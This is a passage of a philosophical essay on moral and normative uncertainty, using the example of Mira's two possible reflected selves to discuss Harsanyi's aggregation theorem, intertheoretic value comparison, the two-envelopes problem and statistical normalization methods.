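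*Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a forum post about combining humanity's preferences, warns that an artificial intelligence that used any method other than a weighted sum of utilities could make a choice that is worse for everyone. Following only the most likely self has a similar problem. Self 1 finds b and c equally good, so if Mira ignored Self 2, she would have no objection to breaking her promise for no benefit.

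If Mira tries to repair the rule by letting Self 2 break ties, she prefers c to b. But Self 1 finds a gamble with a one-in-a-billion chance of a, and b otherwise, very slightly better than c. There is then no tie to break, so Mira takes the gamble and gives up the farm. This pattern violates expected utility theory, because if c is better than b, a small enough chance of a cannot make up the difference.

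This is a reason to use a weighted sum even if reflection is a chance process and no run is privileged. Mira only has to want a ranking that is consistent across gambles and never overrides her selves when they agree. But the conditions don't include the probability of 0.6, so an aggregate that gave Self 2 ninety-nine times the weight of Self 1 would satisfy them.

### Riedener's version for uncertainty about value

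Riedener (2015), in *Maximising expected value under axiological uncertainty*, adapts the argument to someone who is unsure which axiology is true. An axiology is a theory of which outcomes are better than others. The lotteries are now over pairs of an axiology and an outcome. For Mira, one such pair would be "Self 1's values are mine, and I sell the farm." Different lotteries can give Self 1 different probabilities. They can also make the outcome depend on which self's values are hers, as if a demon who knew the answer had built a button that sells the farm only if they are Self 1's.

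As before, each axiology and the overall ranking must obey expected utility theory. The Pareto condition applies whenever two lotteries give the axiologies the same probabilities. The theorem then yields a single function u(i, x), the value of outcome x if axiology i is true, with only one zero and one unit left to choose for all the axiologies together. If Self 1 has probability p, the overall value of x is

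p·u(1, x) + (1 − p)·u(2, x).

This is the formula in the last column of Mira's table, but it now contains the probabilities. It also contains k, because u(1, x) and u(2, x) share a unit. Riedener uses this to define comparisons between axiologies. On this definition, a difference in value on one axiology equals a difference on another if the two differences count equally in the overall ranking.

Andrew Sepielli objected in 2009 that a definition of this kind assumes the averaging rule it is meant to help justify. The reply is that the conditions, not the definition, rule out most alternatives to averaging. A person who is cautious about moral risk, or who always follows their favorite theory, breaks one of the conditions however we define the comparisons. The definition adds only that we describe an axiology's values as larger if it always counts for more than its probability alone would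 explain.

The reply answers the charge of circularity but doesn't help Mira much. She can read k off her overall ranking only if she already has one that fixes how much of the charity's money the promise is worth. Harsanyi similarly thought that someone whose choices are rational and impartial must act as if they compared different people's utilities, even without enough facts to do so, just as a rational bettor must act as if they had probabilities. On this view, k describes the trade-offs Mira accepts but gives her no reason to accept them.

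The hardest condition for Mira to meet is that her overall ranking be complete. Riedener extends the theorem to axiologies that are only partly comparable. Mira might then be able to say only that k lies between 0.5 and 2. Since a and c tie when k is 0.75, which is within that range, she could not rank them.

### Why choices reveal only the product

In Mira's table, Self 2's weight is 0.4k, a probability multiplied by a scale. Suppose we learn from her choices that she finds a and d equally good, so the two selves have equal weight. Self 1 could have probability 0.5 with k at 1, 0.6 with k at 1.5, or 0.9 with k at 9. All three combinations give the same ranking of all her options and all gambles over them.

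Decision theorists call this the problem of state-dependent utility. A state is a way the world might be, such as rainy or dry, that the person choosing is unsure about. Someone who pays a lot for an umbrella may think rain is likely, or may think it fairly unlikely but hate getting wet. In 1954 Leonard Savage showed how to derive a person's probabilities from their preferences among bets, but his derivation assumes that each prize is worth the same in every state. Edi Karni, in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, objects that this assumption makes the theory much less general. In *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities* (1991), Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane found that simply dropping the assumption allows a continuum of compromises between two people who disagree, but leaves each person's probabilities and utilities extremely underdetermined by their preferences.

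For Mira, the state is the self she would become. Keeping the farm idle is worth everything to Self 2 and nothing to Self 1, so value depends on the state by definition. She can't use Savage's assumption that value is independent of the state, even as an approximation.

Mira could instead ask what she would do if the probabilities were different. Suppose she judges that she would be torn between a and c if Self 1 had a probability of two thirds. Then a would score 2/3 and c would score 1/3 + k/3, so k must be 1. Riedener's lotteries include comparisons like this one. But the method works only if she can accept the stated probability without adjusting it while she thinks. It also assumes that she knows what a probability over values is, and Riedener grants that his theorem takes this notion as a primitive that needs its own account.

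The probability may still be real. *Realism and representations in decision theory* argues that two descriptions can determine the same preferences without being psychologically equivalent. Mira may really be 60 percent confident, and a psychologist might have evidence of this that doesn't come from her choices.

Once Mira has the products, she also doesn't need the separate factors. New evidence that doubles the odds of Self 1 doubles its weight relative to Self 2's, whatever k is, and the value of finding out which self is right depends only on the two weights. But Mira starts with the 0.6 and without k, so she can't calculate the products.

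### Fair lotteries

In 1967 Peter Diamond questioned whether a society's ranking should obey expected utility theory. If two people have equal claims to something that can't be divided, and giving it to either is equally good, the theory implies that tossing a coin for it is no better than handing it to the first person. Yet the toss seems better, because it gives the second person a fair chance.

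A similar case arises for Mira if k is 1.5 and the charity accepts only the full price of the farm, so that she has to choose between a and d. Both options score 0.6, and so does any lottery between them. If she owes her selves fairness, a lottery should score higher than either option. Rules that multiply the selves' expected utilities do score a lottery higher, which is one sign that they violate the theorem's conditions.

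A commenter on the forum post about humankind gives a version that doesn't appeal to fairness as a value. One agent wants at least 90 percent of the universe turned into paperclips, and another wants the same amount turned into staples. If they fight, each has a 30 percent chance of winning. Any certain outcome leaves at least one of them worse off than fighting, but an even lottery gives each a 50 percent chance. An arbiter who must leave neither worse off than fighting must therefore prefer the lottery to both certain outcomes, which no weighted sum allows. Another commenter replied that the agents could agree to toss a coin and then hand control to an ordinary expected utility maximizer that produces the winning outcome. This would give each the same chance, but the first commenter answered, correctly, that preferring the coin toss would still violate expected utility theory.

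A person who loses without a coin toss can complain that they never had a chance. It is harder to see why a possible self should have such a claim. If Mira's 0.6 measures ignorance, one of the two selves is a mistaken guess about her values, and fairness gives her no reason to act on a mistaken guess. The objection has more force if reflection is a chance process, since neither self is then a mistake. But a self that never comes to exist still doesn't lose anything. If anyone is owed something here, it is Mira, who may feel that she would betray part of herself by never giving it a chance.

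If she feels that way, she can count "selling after a fair toss" as a different outcome from "selling without one" and give the first a bonus. This keeps her ranking consistent with expected utility theory but can bring it into conflict with the Pareto condition. Suppose the bonus is 0.05 and each self values a new option at 0.52. With k at 1.5, the new option scores 0.624. An even toss between a and d gives each self an expected 0.5, for a score of 0.6, which the bonus raises to 0.65. Mira would toss the coin even though both selves would prefer the new option. Fleurbaey, Gajdos and Zuber (2014) describe the same problem for anyone who wants society to be more egalitarian than Harsanyi's theorem allows and must therefore choose between irrationality and paternalism. Mira can avoid the conflict if her selves care about fair procedures, but their utilities would then already include the bonus.

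### What the utilities measure

Amartya Sen and John Weymark accepted the mathematics of Harsanyi's theorem but denied that it supports utilitarianism. Harsanyi's utilities come from preferences over gambles, and the theorem doesn't show that they measure how well off people are. They might measure an increasing function of well-being, such as its square root. Adding up square roots would give extra weight to people who are badly off, which is a different moral view from utilitarianism.

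The objection matters in Mira's case. Self 1's utility of 0.5 for c means that it considers c as good as an even chance of a or z. Suppose instead that Self 1 thinks half the money does half as much good but dislikes gambling with patients' treatment, so that its utility is the square root of the good done. Its utility for c rises to about 0.71, and a and c now tie when k is about 0.44. Only Self 1's attitude to risk has changed, not its view of how much good each gift does.

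Greaves defends Harsanyi by arguing that "well-being" did not refer to a definite quantity when the early utilitarians used it, so Harsanyi could make it precise by using preferences over gambles. Similarly, we can compare the sizes of boxes by seeing which fit through a door, but "twice the size" could mean twice the side length or twice the volume. Other measures of well-being need their own assumptions. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that we could measure how good a state is by how many years in it are worth one year in a better state, but this assumes that well-being adds up over time and so rules out diminishing returns to a longer life.

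Greaves has a good case that "well-being" is vague, but Mira doesn't need to settle that question to use the theorem. If she wants a consistent ranking of gambles that respects her selves' agreement, she should add the utilities that represent their preferences over gambles, whatever else those utilities measure. Sen's point matters again when she looks for k. She might decide that keeping the promise matters as much as curing a hundred patients. That judgment compares amounts of value, so to turn it into a weight, she also has to know how each self's utilities relate to those amounts.

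Greaves accepts a second criticism, that Harsanyi's theorem by itself supports only a weighted sum of well-being and doesn't show that everyone should count equally. In a society, impartiality can justify counting everyone equally. If two outcomes are equally good whenever they differ only in who has which level of well-being, everyone's utilities must be on the same scale. But this requires us to know when two people are equally well off. To use a similar argument, Mira would have to know when the two selves' values are satisfied to the same degree, which again requires comparing them.

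### Selves who disagree about risk

Mira faces an empirical risk that the charity will waste the money and a normative risk that she will act on the wrong values. *Decision Under Normative Uncertainty* (Dietrich and Jabarian 2018) compares four rules for handling these risks. The usual expected-value rule applies each moral view's own attitude to empirical risk but is neutral about normative risk. A second rule is neutral about both. The other two base their attitude to normative risk on the moral views' attitudes to risk. One of them does the same for empirical risk, while the other is neutral about it.

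For example, suppose both selves are cautious and judge a gamble by the average square root of the amounts of value at stake. An even chance of 1 or nothing is then only as good to them as 0.25 for certain. Option a involves no empirical risk, but it is worth 1 if Self 1 is right and nothing if Self 2 is. With k, now a scale for amounts of value, set at 1, the usual rule gives a 0.6, though both selves would value a 60 percent chance of 1 at only 0.36. If Mira applies their caution to her doubt about which of them is right, a scores 0.36 and c scores about 0.68, and the two options tie when k is only about 0.19. Applying caution between selves also depends on where each self's zero lies, so it needs a common zero in addition to a common unit, which is all a weighted sum needs.

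The rule that is neutral about both kinds of risk is hard to defend. If Mira were certain that Self 1's values were hers, it would still require her to take gambles that Self 1 thinks reckless. The usual rule avoids this but has a less obvious fault when it averages amounts of value. In the earlier case where a and d both score 0.6, each cautious self now values an even toss between them at a quarter of what it would get from its favorite, so the toss scores only 0.3. Mira would make sacrifices to avoid a toss between two options that she finds equally good. This preference is the opposite of Diamond's, and it also violates expected utility theory.

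Dietrich and Jabarian conditionally defend the rule that takes its attitude to both kinds of risk from the competing views, because it respects what those views imply about risk and doesn't impose an attitude from outside. When all the selves share one attitude, as in the example, the rule is equivalent to adding the utilities that represent their preferences over gambles, so it fits Harsanyi's theorem.

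It is harder to apply when the selves differ in their attitudes to risk. Suppose Self 1 is risk-averse and Self 2 is risk-neutral. Mira has to choose between a certain 0.3 and an even chance of 1 or nothing in a matter that only Self 1 cares about, and Self 1 prefers the certain 0.3. One way to be impartial is to let each self evaluate each option as a gamble that includes the chance that the other self is right, and then average their scores, weighted by each self's probability. The certain option scores about 0.14 and the gamble about 0.17. Mira would therefore gamble because Self 2 is risk-neutral, which breaks the Pareto condition, since Self 1 prefers the certain option and Self 2 has no stake in the result.

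In the published version, *Decision under normative uncertainty*, Dietrich and Jabarian show that maximizing expected value has several formulations, which recommend the same decisions only under a particular condition. These formulations agree when every self is neutral about risk. Harsanyi's sum of utilities works even when the selves differ in caution, as long as each obeys expected utility theory, because each self's utilities already reflect its caution.

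The theorem doesn't apply if Self 2 refuses any risk of breaking the promise. Mira would follow that refusal if she were certain that Self 2's values were her reflected values, so her overall ranking could not obey expected utility theory either. Describing the outcomes in more detail sometimes removes the conflict, for example by counting "keeping the promise after gambling with it" as worse than simply keeping it. This works for a self who minds having taken the risk, but not for one who holds that no gain to the charity could justify any chance of losing the farm.

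## Comparing the selves' values by their content

Mira should keep the farm if k is above 0.75, but she can't work out from Harsanyi's conditions and the selves' utilities whether it is. However, each self also has reasons for its ranking of the options, and several philosophers have tried to compare rival values by looking at the reasons behind them.

### A shared concern as the unit

Jacob Ross and Andrew Sepielli suggested comparing moral theories through something they share. If the difference in value between two options is the same under two theories, that difference can serve as a common unit.

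Mira's table covers only the charity and the promise, so we have to add to it to try this method. Suppose sparing Mira's sister an hour of pain is worth 0.02 to Self 1 and 0.01 to Self 2. If the hour matters equally to both, then 0.02 = 0.01k, so k = 2, and keeping the farm wins by 1.1 to 0.6. But suppose also that an evening with an old friend is worth 0.01 to Self 1 and 0.02 to Self 2. If we equate the evenings instead, k = 0.5, and selling the farm wins by 0.6 to 0.5.

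Self 1 would give up two evenings to spare the sister an hour of pain, and Self 2 would give up only half an evening. So the selves must differ in how much they value an evening, how much they value sparing her the pain, or both, but we can't tell which from their utilities.

Sepielli's 2009 version of the proposal requires more agreement than this, namely three outcomes that both theories rank in the same order and with the same ratio between the gaps in value. Hedden shows that it can still produce a contradiction. Totalism ranks worlds by total happiness and Averagism by average happiness. For worlds with one inhabitant, whose happiness is 10, 4 or 2, the first gap is three times the second on both theories, so we can give these worlds the values 10, 4 and 2 on both. The ratio is also the same on both theories for worlds with two inhabitants who are both at 10, 4 or 2. But on the scale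 we have set, these worlds are worth 20, 8 and 4 on Totalism and 10, 4 and 2 on Averagism. If we had started with the two-person worlds, one unit of Totalism would have counted for half as much relative to Averagism.

*Moral Uncertainty* finds the same problem with two views about saving lives, one that counts the years a person lives and one that counts the square root of that number. On both views, saving two sixteen-year-olds, who would each live another nine years, does twice as much good as saving one. If one rescue is given the same value on both views, a unit on the square-root view is worth nine units on the other. If the people are sixty-four instead, a unit on the square-root view is worth more than sixteen. Sepielli has since given up the proposal because of this inconsistency.

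Tarsney's *Intertheoretic Value Comparison* offers a narrower version, which looks for classes of theories whose shared principles are strong enough to support a comparison. If one theory values pleasure and beauty and another values beauty and knowledge, we should assume, other things being equal, that beauty gives equally strong reasons on both. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord test this assumption with three theories. A unit of pleasure is worth a unit of knowledge on the first, a unit of knowledge is worth a unit of beauty on the second, and a unit of beauty is worth two units of pleasure on the third. If each value keeps its strength from one theory to the next, a unit of pleasure is worth two units of pleasure, which is a contradiction.

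Tarsney answers that a person who accepts all three exchange rates needs some belief that explains why a value is stronger on one theory than on another. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord object that this begs the question, because a sceptic denies that anyone needs beliefs about such comparisons. They have a point if the aim is to refute the sceptic. But Mira's aim is more modest, and asking for an explanation helps her.

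Self 1 cares about medical charity, so it may well put extra weight on pain. Self 2 cares about loyalty, so it may put extra weight on old friends. If the sister's pain matters at least as much to Self 1 as to Self 2, then k is at most 2. If the friend matters at least as much to Self 2 as to Self 1, then k is at least 0.5. The two anchors, which seemed to contradict each other, therefore give Mira a range of 0.5 to 2. The range includes 0.75, so it doesn't settle her choice, but a concern unrelated to medicine or loyalty might narrow it. For example, if both selves valued an evening of music at 0.01, and Mira could find no reason for either to have come to care more or less about music, k = 1 would be a sensible estimate.

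We could also compare two values through a third view that includes both. *Moral Uncertainty* describes Abel, who doesn't know whether pleasure, achievement, or both matter, but is sure how they would trade off if both did. He can use that exchange rate to compare the view that only pleasure matters with the view that only achievement does. Mira could do the same if some runs of her reflection ended with a third self who cared about both the charity and the promise. If that self thought keeping the promise exactly as good as giving away the full price of the farm, k would be 1. This assumes that the promise matters as much to a self who cares about nothing else as it does to the third self. It also requires the third self to have an exchange rate. Beth, the book's other character, is certain that pleasure and achievement would be incomparable if both mattered, so she has no reason to compare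 the theories that value only one of them.

### The two-envelopes problem

If Mira can't choose between k = 2 and k = 0.5, she might average them. Whether that works depends on how a puzzle about averaging ratios is resolved.

Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that helping an animal is worth as much as helping a human, and a 50 percent chance that it is worth only 0.01 as much. If we fix the value of helping a human at 1, helping an animal has an expected value of 0.505, so helping ten animals is better than helping one human, by 5.05 to 1. If we instead fix the value of helping an animal at 1, helping a human is worth either 1 or 100, with an expected value of 50.5, so helping one human is better than helping ten animals, by 50.5 to 10.

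| View | Helping one human | Helping one animal |
|---|---|---|
| Animals count equally | 1 | 1 |
| Animals count 0.01 as much, human value fixed | 1 | 0.01 |
| Animals count 0.01 as much, animal value fixed | 100 | 1 |

The last two rows represent the same preferences, because one is the other multiplied by 100. The two calculations therefore differ only in the relative scale of the two views, which k measures in Mira's case.

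The name comes from a puzzle in which one envelope holds twice as much money as another and a person picks one at random. If the chosen envelope holds x, the other seems equally likely to hold 2x or x/2, which averages 1.25x, so it seems the person should swap. After swapping, the same reasoning would lead them to swap back. The mistake is to treat x as one fixed amount, when it is the smaller sum in the first case and the larger sum in the second. Measured in dollars, the two envelopes have the same expected value.

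In Reducing Suffering's *Two Envelopes Problem for Brain Size and Moral Uncertainty*, Brian Tomasik argues that this solution works for uncertainty about facts but not about values. Suppose someone cares only about how many neurons fire per second in certain pleasure centers of the brain. They know the figure for a human but not for elephants, and think two elephants together are equally likely to have half or twice as much of this activity as one human. The two elephants then have an expected value of 1.25 humans. There is no paradox, because brain activity is measured in the same unit in both cases. If the person is instead unsure whether to count brains by size or equally, each view has its own utility function with an arbitrary unit, and the average depends on how we scale the two functions relative to each other.

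Tomasik says that the probabilities can describe which view someone would adopt after learning and thinking more, so the problem covers Mira. It covers her even if the result of her reflection is a fact about her psychology, because that fact determines which utility function is hers and, unlike the neurons, is not a quantity that both functions measure.

Reducing Suffering also quotes an example by the forum writer AlexMennen about someone who is unsure of their own preferences. They prefer B to A and C to B, and think the gap between A and C is equally likely to be two or ten times the gap between A and B. They can have B for certain, or a gamble with a 20 percent chance of C and an 80 percent chance of A. If A is set to 0 and B to 1, the gamble has an expected value of 1.2 and beats B. If A is set to 0 and C to 1, B has an expected value of 0.3 and beats the gamble, which has an expected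 value of 0.2.

Mira's average has the same defect. If k is equally likely to be 2 or 0.5, it averages 1.25 in Self 1's unit. In Self 2's unit, the factor for Self 1's utilities is 1/k, which also averages 1.25, equivalent to k = 0.8. Both values of k are above 0.75, so she keeps the farm either way. But if Self 1 had a probability of two thirds, a and c would tie at k = 1, and the choice of unit would decide whether she sold it.

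One proposed solution to the animal version is to hold human value fixed because people understand suffering through their own experience. Learning how many neurons produce a headache doesn't make it hurt more or less. On this view, the open question is the factual one of how far animals have whatever makes human suffering matter. The argument is good when we are uncertain about the nature of a single thing we already value. It is much weaker when someone is unsure how pain compares with an unfulfilled wish, since both are familiar and neither is a better choice of unit. Mira's doubt about a charity and a promise is of this second kind.

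Using the median instead of the average also removes the dependence on the unit, because the median of 1/k is one over the median of k. But the median doesn't depend on how large the extreme values are, and in the animal example every ratio from 0.01 to 1 is a median. Tomasik would rather let the competing views bargain over resources than average them.

### The sceptics' case

Some philosophers take these difficulties to show that there is no correct comparison to find. Edward Gracely argued that the judgments of different ethical theories are not comparable, and John Broome holds that they almost never are. Their most general argument starts from the fact that the unit of a utility function is arbitrary. If a theory is only a ranking of options and gambles, then two theories have no common unit, and no fact determines k.

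Hedden adds that even natural comparisons have unacceptable results. Suppose a policy would raise the world's population from 6 to 24 billion but halve average happiness. If we measure a world's value by its total happiness on Totalism and its average happiness on Averagism, someone unsure between the theories should adopt the policy unless they think Averagism is more than twelve billion times as likely as Totalism. Multiplying Averagism's values by a large number only changes how large a population increase must be for Totalism to outweigh Averagism. Hedden finds nothing in either theory that determines what that size should be.

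*Moral Uncertainty* answers the general argument with cases in which a comparison seems obvious. Suppose two utilitarian views agree completely about humans, but only one counts animals. It is natural to think that saving a human life matters equally on both, and that more is at stake in a world full of animals if the view that counts them is right. A sceptic could say that such judgments concern only how each view ranks the options. When James calls an affair a minor wrong and Jane calls it an abomination, perhaps he ranks it between jaywalking and lying, and she ranks it between lying and murder. But rank alone can't explain why a small chance of a serious wrong seems to outweigh a larger chance of a trivial one.

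The same authors reject the argument from swamping because they think a view with more at stake should count for more. Before the first atomic test, Edward Teller raised the possibility that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. This possibility would have dominated any calculation of expected value, but nobody would conclude from this that the end of the world would matter less if Teller were right. Their reply is fair once we know the stakes, but Hedden's complaint is that we have no principled way of knowing them. His example shows that some pairs of theories may lack a common scale. It doesn't show that all do, and Mira needs to compare only one pair.

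### Amplified values and a universal scale

The argument from the arbitrary unit assumes that two theories can't differ if they rank every gamble the same way. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord deny this. In their example, a woman believes her family and friends matter more than strangers, because her relationships with them give their welfare extra value. She then becomes convinced that everyone matters equally. She might think relationships never added any value, so her family matters less than she had believed. Or she might come to think of everyone as kin, so strangers matter more than she had believed.

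Both views support the same choices, even between gambles, but the second is an *amplified* version of the first, with every difference in value larger by the same factor. *Moral Uncertainty* points out several other differences. Only the second view appeals to a relationship as a reason for saving a stranger. The views also make different feelings appropriate. On the first, she has lost something and may be disappointed, whereas on the second she may feel a new connection with people she has never met.

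Self 2 could be amplified in the same way. One version might have stopped caring about the charity's patients and kept its old concern for the promise. Another might have come to see the promise as so solemn that the patients no longer matter in comparison. Both have the utilities 0, 0, 1 and 1 in Mira's table, but k is plausibly higher for the second. To tell them apart, Mira could look for evidence in the selves' reasons and regrets, which a table of utilities leaves out.

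The book borrows from a debate about physical quantities to explain what makes such comparisons true. Some philosophers think mass consists entirely of relations between objects, such as one being heavier than another. Others think each object has a mass of its own and that the relations follow from these masses. Only the second group can easily make sense of a world just like ours except that everything is twice as massive. The book proposes that options likewise have their own degrees of choice-worthiness. If so, we can directly compare how choice-worthy an option would be if one theory were true with how choice-worthy it would be if another were true.

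A universal scale of this kind would in principle solve the two-envelopes problem for Mira. She should average k and use 1.25 if she knows where Self 1's values lie on the scale and is unsure only about Self 2's, and she should use 0.8 if the reverse is true. But the book acknowledges that explaining what makes a comparison true doesn't tell us which comparisons are true. The proposal also depends on moral realism, the view that there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks. A realist can use it if reflection is a way of discovering those facts. But if Mira's reflected values are simply whatever she would end up caring about, the scale would have to measure how much she would care, and a property of the options that is independent of her seems irrelevant to that.

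Sepielli suggests using blame as the common scale, so that two wrongs are equally serious if someone who accepted the relevant theories would be equally disposed to blame a person for them. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord reply that someone might find a theory too depressing to blame anyone, even though the wrongs it identifies are no less serious. Hedden notes that a theory might also imply that no one is ever to blame, because it implies that there is no free will. Mira would have a similar problem if she compared her selves' values by how guilty each self would feel, since one self might feel less guilt just because it has a calmer temperament.

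### Reading k off choices or desires

Ross also proposed a way of comparing theories that doesn't rely on anything they share. Suppose someone is choosing between veal and a vegetarian wrap and is unsure whether Peter Singer is right about animals. On Ross's proposal, saying that the difference between the dishes is a hundred times as great on Singer's theory as on the traditional one means, among other things, that the wrap is the rational choice if and only if the person's confidence in Singer's theory is above about 1 percent. Riedener's theorem gives this approach a mathematical basis, because a consistent overall ranking fixes the scale for comparing the theories.

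*Moral Uncertainty* objects that this reverses the order of explanation. Kate is 80 percent confident in ordinary views about how to spend her money and 20 percent confident in Singer's view that she must give much of it to people in extreme poverty. It seems appropriate for her to give because we already think more is at stake on Singer's view. Hedden raises a more practical objection. Expected utility theory is useful for making people's preferences consistent because they already have many preferences. But he has almost no independent intuitions about what someone should do when they are unsure between moral theories, except when they are nearly certain of one.

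Mira can't narrow k much by judging cases in which one self is nearly certain. Suppose she is sure that she should sell the farm if Self 1 has a probability of 99 percent, and keep it if that probability is 1 percent. The first judgment implies that k is below 49.5, and the second that it is above about 0.005. To find out whether k is above 0.75, she would need a firm judgment about a case very close to the one that puzzles her. Still, she can use her judgments about the nearly certain cases to check an estimate of k that she reached another way. If she had arrived at k = 100 by comparing the selves' concern for her sister, her certainty about the 99 percent case would be a good reason to doubt the comparison.

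Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, proposes that a person ask how much they would want an option, supposing a theory were true, rather than how much value the theory gives it. The answers are all strengths of one person's desires, so there is no need to convert units between theories. The method also works for views that assign no values, such as the Ten Commandments, because a person can suppose that lying is forbidden and still consider how much they want to spare a friend's feelings.

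Richard Bradley has objected that a supposition is a standpoint from which we evaluate things, so we can't compare a desire under one supposition with a desire under another. Makins replies that we make such comparisons with beliefs. For example, we can ask whether rain in London, given rain in Leeds, is more likely than tuberculosis, given a positive test. This shows that comparisons across suppositions can be meaningful, but probabilities all run from 0 to 1, while desires have no agreed endpoints. Makins also relies on the claim that the strength of a desire is a real psychological quantity. If it is, the comparison has an answer, though it may be difficult to make.

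Deciding whose desires to use is harder for Mira. Makins describes a lottery winner who is 40 percent confident in an impartial morality and 60 percent confident in one that favors family. On the impartial view, a gift to a malaria charity is worth 1,000 and a gift to relatives is worth 10. On the other view, they are worth 40 and 60. Averaging the theories' own values, weighted by the winner's confidence, favors the charity by 424 to 40. But suppose the winner would want the malaria gift only to degree 30 if the impartial view were true, with the other numbers unchanged. The gift to relatives then wins by 40 to 36.

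Makins sees this flexibility as an advantage, because a theory that makes extreme claims can't determine the choice unless the person would be moved by them. That is reasonable for his account of instrumental rationality, which takes a person's ends as given, but reflected values are meant to correct the person's present ends. If Mira is now rather indifferent to strangers, her desire to help them may stay weak even when she supposes that Self 1 is right, and k will reflect the indifference that Self 1 has overcome. She could remove this bias by using the strength of the desires each self would actually have, but she would again have two sets of desires to compare.

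### Selves who grew from one person

Mira's selves do have a common origin that rival theories lack, since both developed from her. Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* is about a closely related problem, how to choose when one's values will change over time. Pettigrew defends a weighted average of the utilities of a person's past, present and future selves, which also requires a common scale. But a person lives through those selves one after another, whereas at most one of Mira's reflected selves will ever exist.

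Shared biology may help us compare the selves. Hedden, though sceptical about comparing theories, thinks it may be possible to compare two people who undergo the same painful procedure, protest equally loudly and show similar brain activity. The two selves would have nearly the same nervous system, so their pain should be even easier to compare. But how much a toothache would hurt each of them is only part of what their utilities measure. A self who thinks comfort unimportant might feel the toothache just as sharply and still put up with it for a smaller benefit than the other self would.

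People also compare the strength of their convictions over time. In an example from *Moral Uncertainty*, Laura used to think that stealing from big corporations was only mildly wrong and now thinks it outrageous. The comparison makes sense because her wish not to steal has grown stronger along with her belief. *Moral Uncertainty* acknowledges that economists dispute such comparisons, but relies on the common-sense view that people can make them.

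If that view is right, Mira's present values can be used to compare those of the two selves. Suppose she now cares about both the charity and the promise, and thinks keeping the promise is worth as much as donating the full price of the farm. She becomes Self 1 if she stops caring about the promise, and Self 2 if she stops caring about the charity. If each self cares about the remaining value as much as Mira does now, k is 1 and she should keep the farm. If Self 2 cares twice as much about the promise as Mira does now, and Self 1 cares as much about the charity as she does now, k is 2. If Self 1 cares twice as much about the charity, and Self 2 cares as much about the promise as Mira does now, k is 0.5 and she should sell.

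Mira can therefore learn something about k from the path of reflection that she can't learn from its endpoints. Different runs could reach Self 2 by different paths. If half of them left her concern for the promise unchanged and half doubled it, with her concern for the charity unchanged in Self 1, she could use the average, 1.5. This creates no two-envelopes problem because her present concern is the unit throughout. The weakness of this method is that it relies on her present exchange rate, which she may have hoped reflection would correct. She can use that rate to measure how far each self has moved without accepting it as her final judgment, but an error in it would carry over directly into k.

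Jennifer Rose Carr (2020) proposes a way to avoid comparing theories at all. She argues that an uncertain person can assign probabilities directly to hypotheses about how valuable the options are, with all the hypotheses in one unit. Aboodi (2022), in *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparison*, agrees that the average is then unproblematic, but asks how anyone could be justified in using one unit. He imagines Extani, who is unsure whether to eat fish because he can't decide between the philosophers W. D. Ross and Peter Singer. Extani then finds a manuscript by Ross and a blog post by Singer, each recommending a numerical function to maximize. He is now uncertain between two functions and needn't think about theories, but he still has no reason to believe that the functions share a unit.

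Aboodi's second character, Inti, does have a reason. She has conflicting intuitions about whether animal suffering is negligible compared with human concerns, and she builds both hypotheses herself. She first assumes that it is negligible, and assigns 0 to a neutral act, 1 to eating the fish, and −1 to going without. Using the same unit, she then assumes that animal suffering matters as much as human suffering. Her frustration at missing the meal is the same, so going without is still worth −1, but eating the fish is now worth −6. If she finds the two assumptions equally likely, eating has an expected value of −2.5, so she should go without.

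Inti's comparison is justified because she built both hypotheses from her own intuitions and has good evidence that one item, her frustration, has the same value on both. Aboodi adds that it would be just as justified if she thought of the hypotheses as theories, so the solution doesn't depend on avoiding theories. If Mira feels the pull of both the charity and the promise now, she can work out each self's values in a single unit, as Inti does. If she knows the two selves only from a prediction of where her reflection would end, and the prediction consists of two lists of utilities and their probabilities, she is in Extani's position and has no basis for an exchange rate.

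## Fixing a common scale by range or variance

Mira can calculate a value for k even if she knows only the two selves' utilities and probabilities. *Statistical normalization* rescales each self's utilities so that a chosen measure of their spread is the same for every self. k is then Self 1's original spread divided by Self 2's.

### Six measures of spread

The simplest measure is the range, the gap between a self's best and worst options. Economists call range normalization the "zero-one" rule because it usually gives everyone's worst option 0 and best option 1. Ted Lockhart proposed it for moral theories in 2000 as the "Principle of Equity among Moral Theories". According to *Moral Uncertainty*, Lockhart defended it by comparing it to an election that counts all votes equally, however strongly the voters feel.

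Amartya Sen had already doubted that the zero-one rule was especially fair. In 1970 he pointed out that we could just as well set everyone's worst option at 0 and make each person's utilities add up to 1. If everyone rates the same number of options, this equalizes the gap between the mean and the worst option, so it is called *mean-min* normalization. Andrew Sepielli asked why we shouldn't instead equalize the gap between the best option and the mean, which is *max-mean* normalization.

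Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, add three methods that use the utility of every option. Variance normalization equalizes the average squared distance from the mean, or equivalently its square root, the standard deviation. The others equalize the average distance from the median and the average gap between two options. For Mira's four options, the six methods give these results:

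| Measure of spread | Self 1 | Self 2 | k | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 1 | 1 | 1 | c |
| Max-mean | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | c |
| Mean-min | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | c |
| Standard deviation | 0.354 | 0.5 | 0.707 | a |
| Mean absolute deviation from the median | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | a |
| Mean absolute difference | 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.75 | a and c tie |

The methods disagree because Self 1 puts two options halfway between its best and worst, while Self 2 puts every option at one end or the other. Both selves have the same range, but any measure that also counts the options in the middle gives Self 2's utilities a larger spread and so reduces k.

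This disagreement matters for Mira because her probability for Self 1 is 0.6. Under all six methods, she should sell the farm if that probability is above two thirds and keep it if it is below one half.

### Equal say

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord think a principle of *equal say* gives good reason to prefer some of these methods to others. According to this principle, theories that a person finds equally credible should have equal influence over what the person does. By this standard, a scale is biased if it makes total utilitarianism nearly always outweigh average utilitarianism, as in Hedden's population example, or nearly always lose to it.

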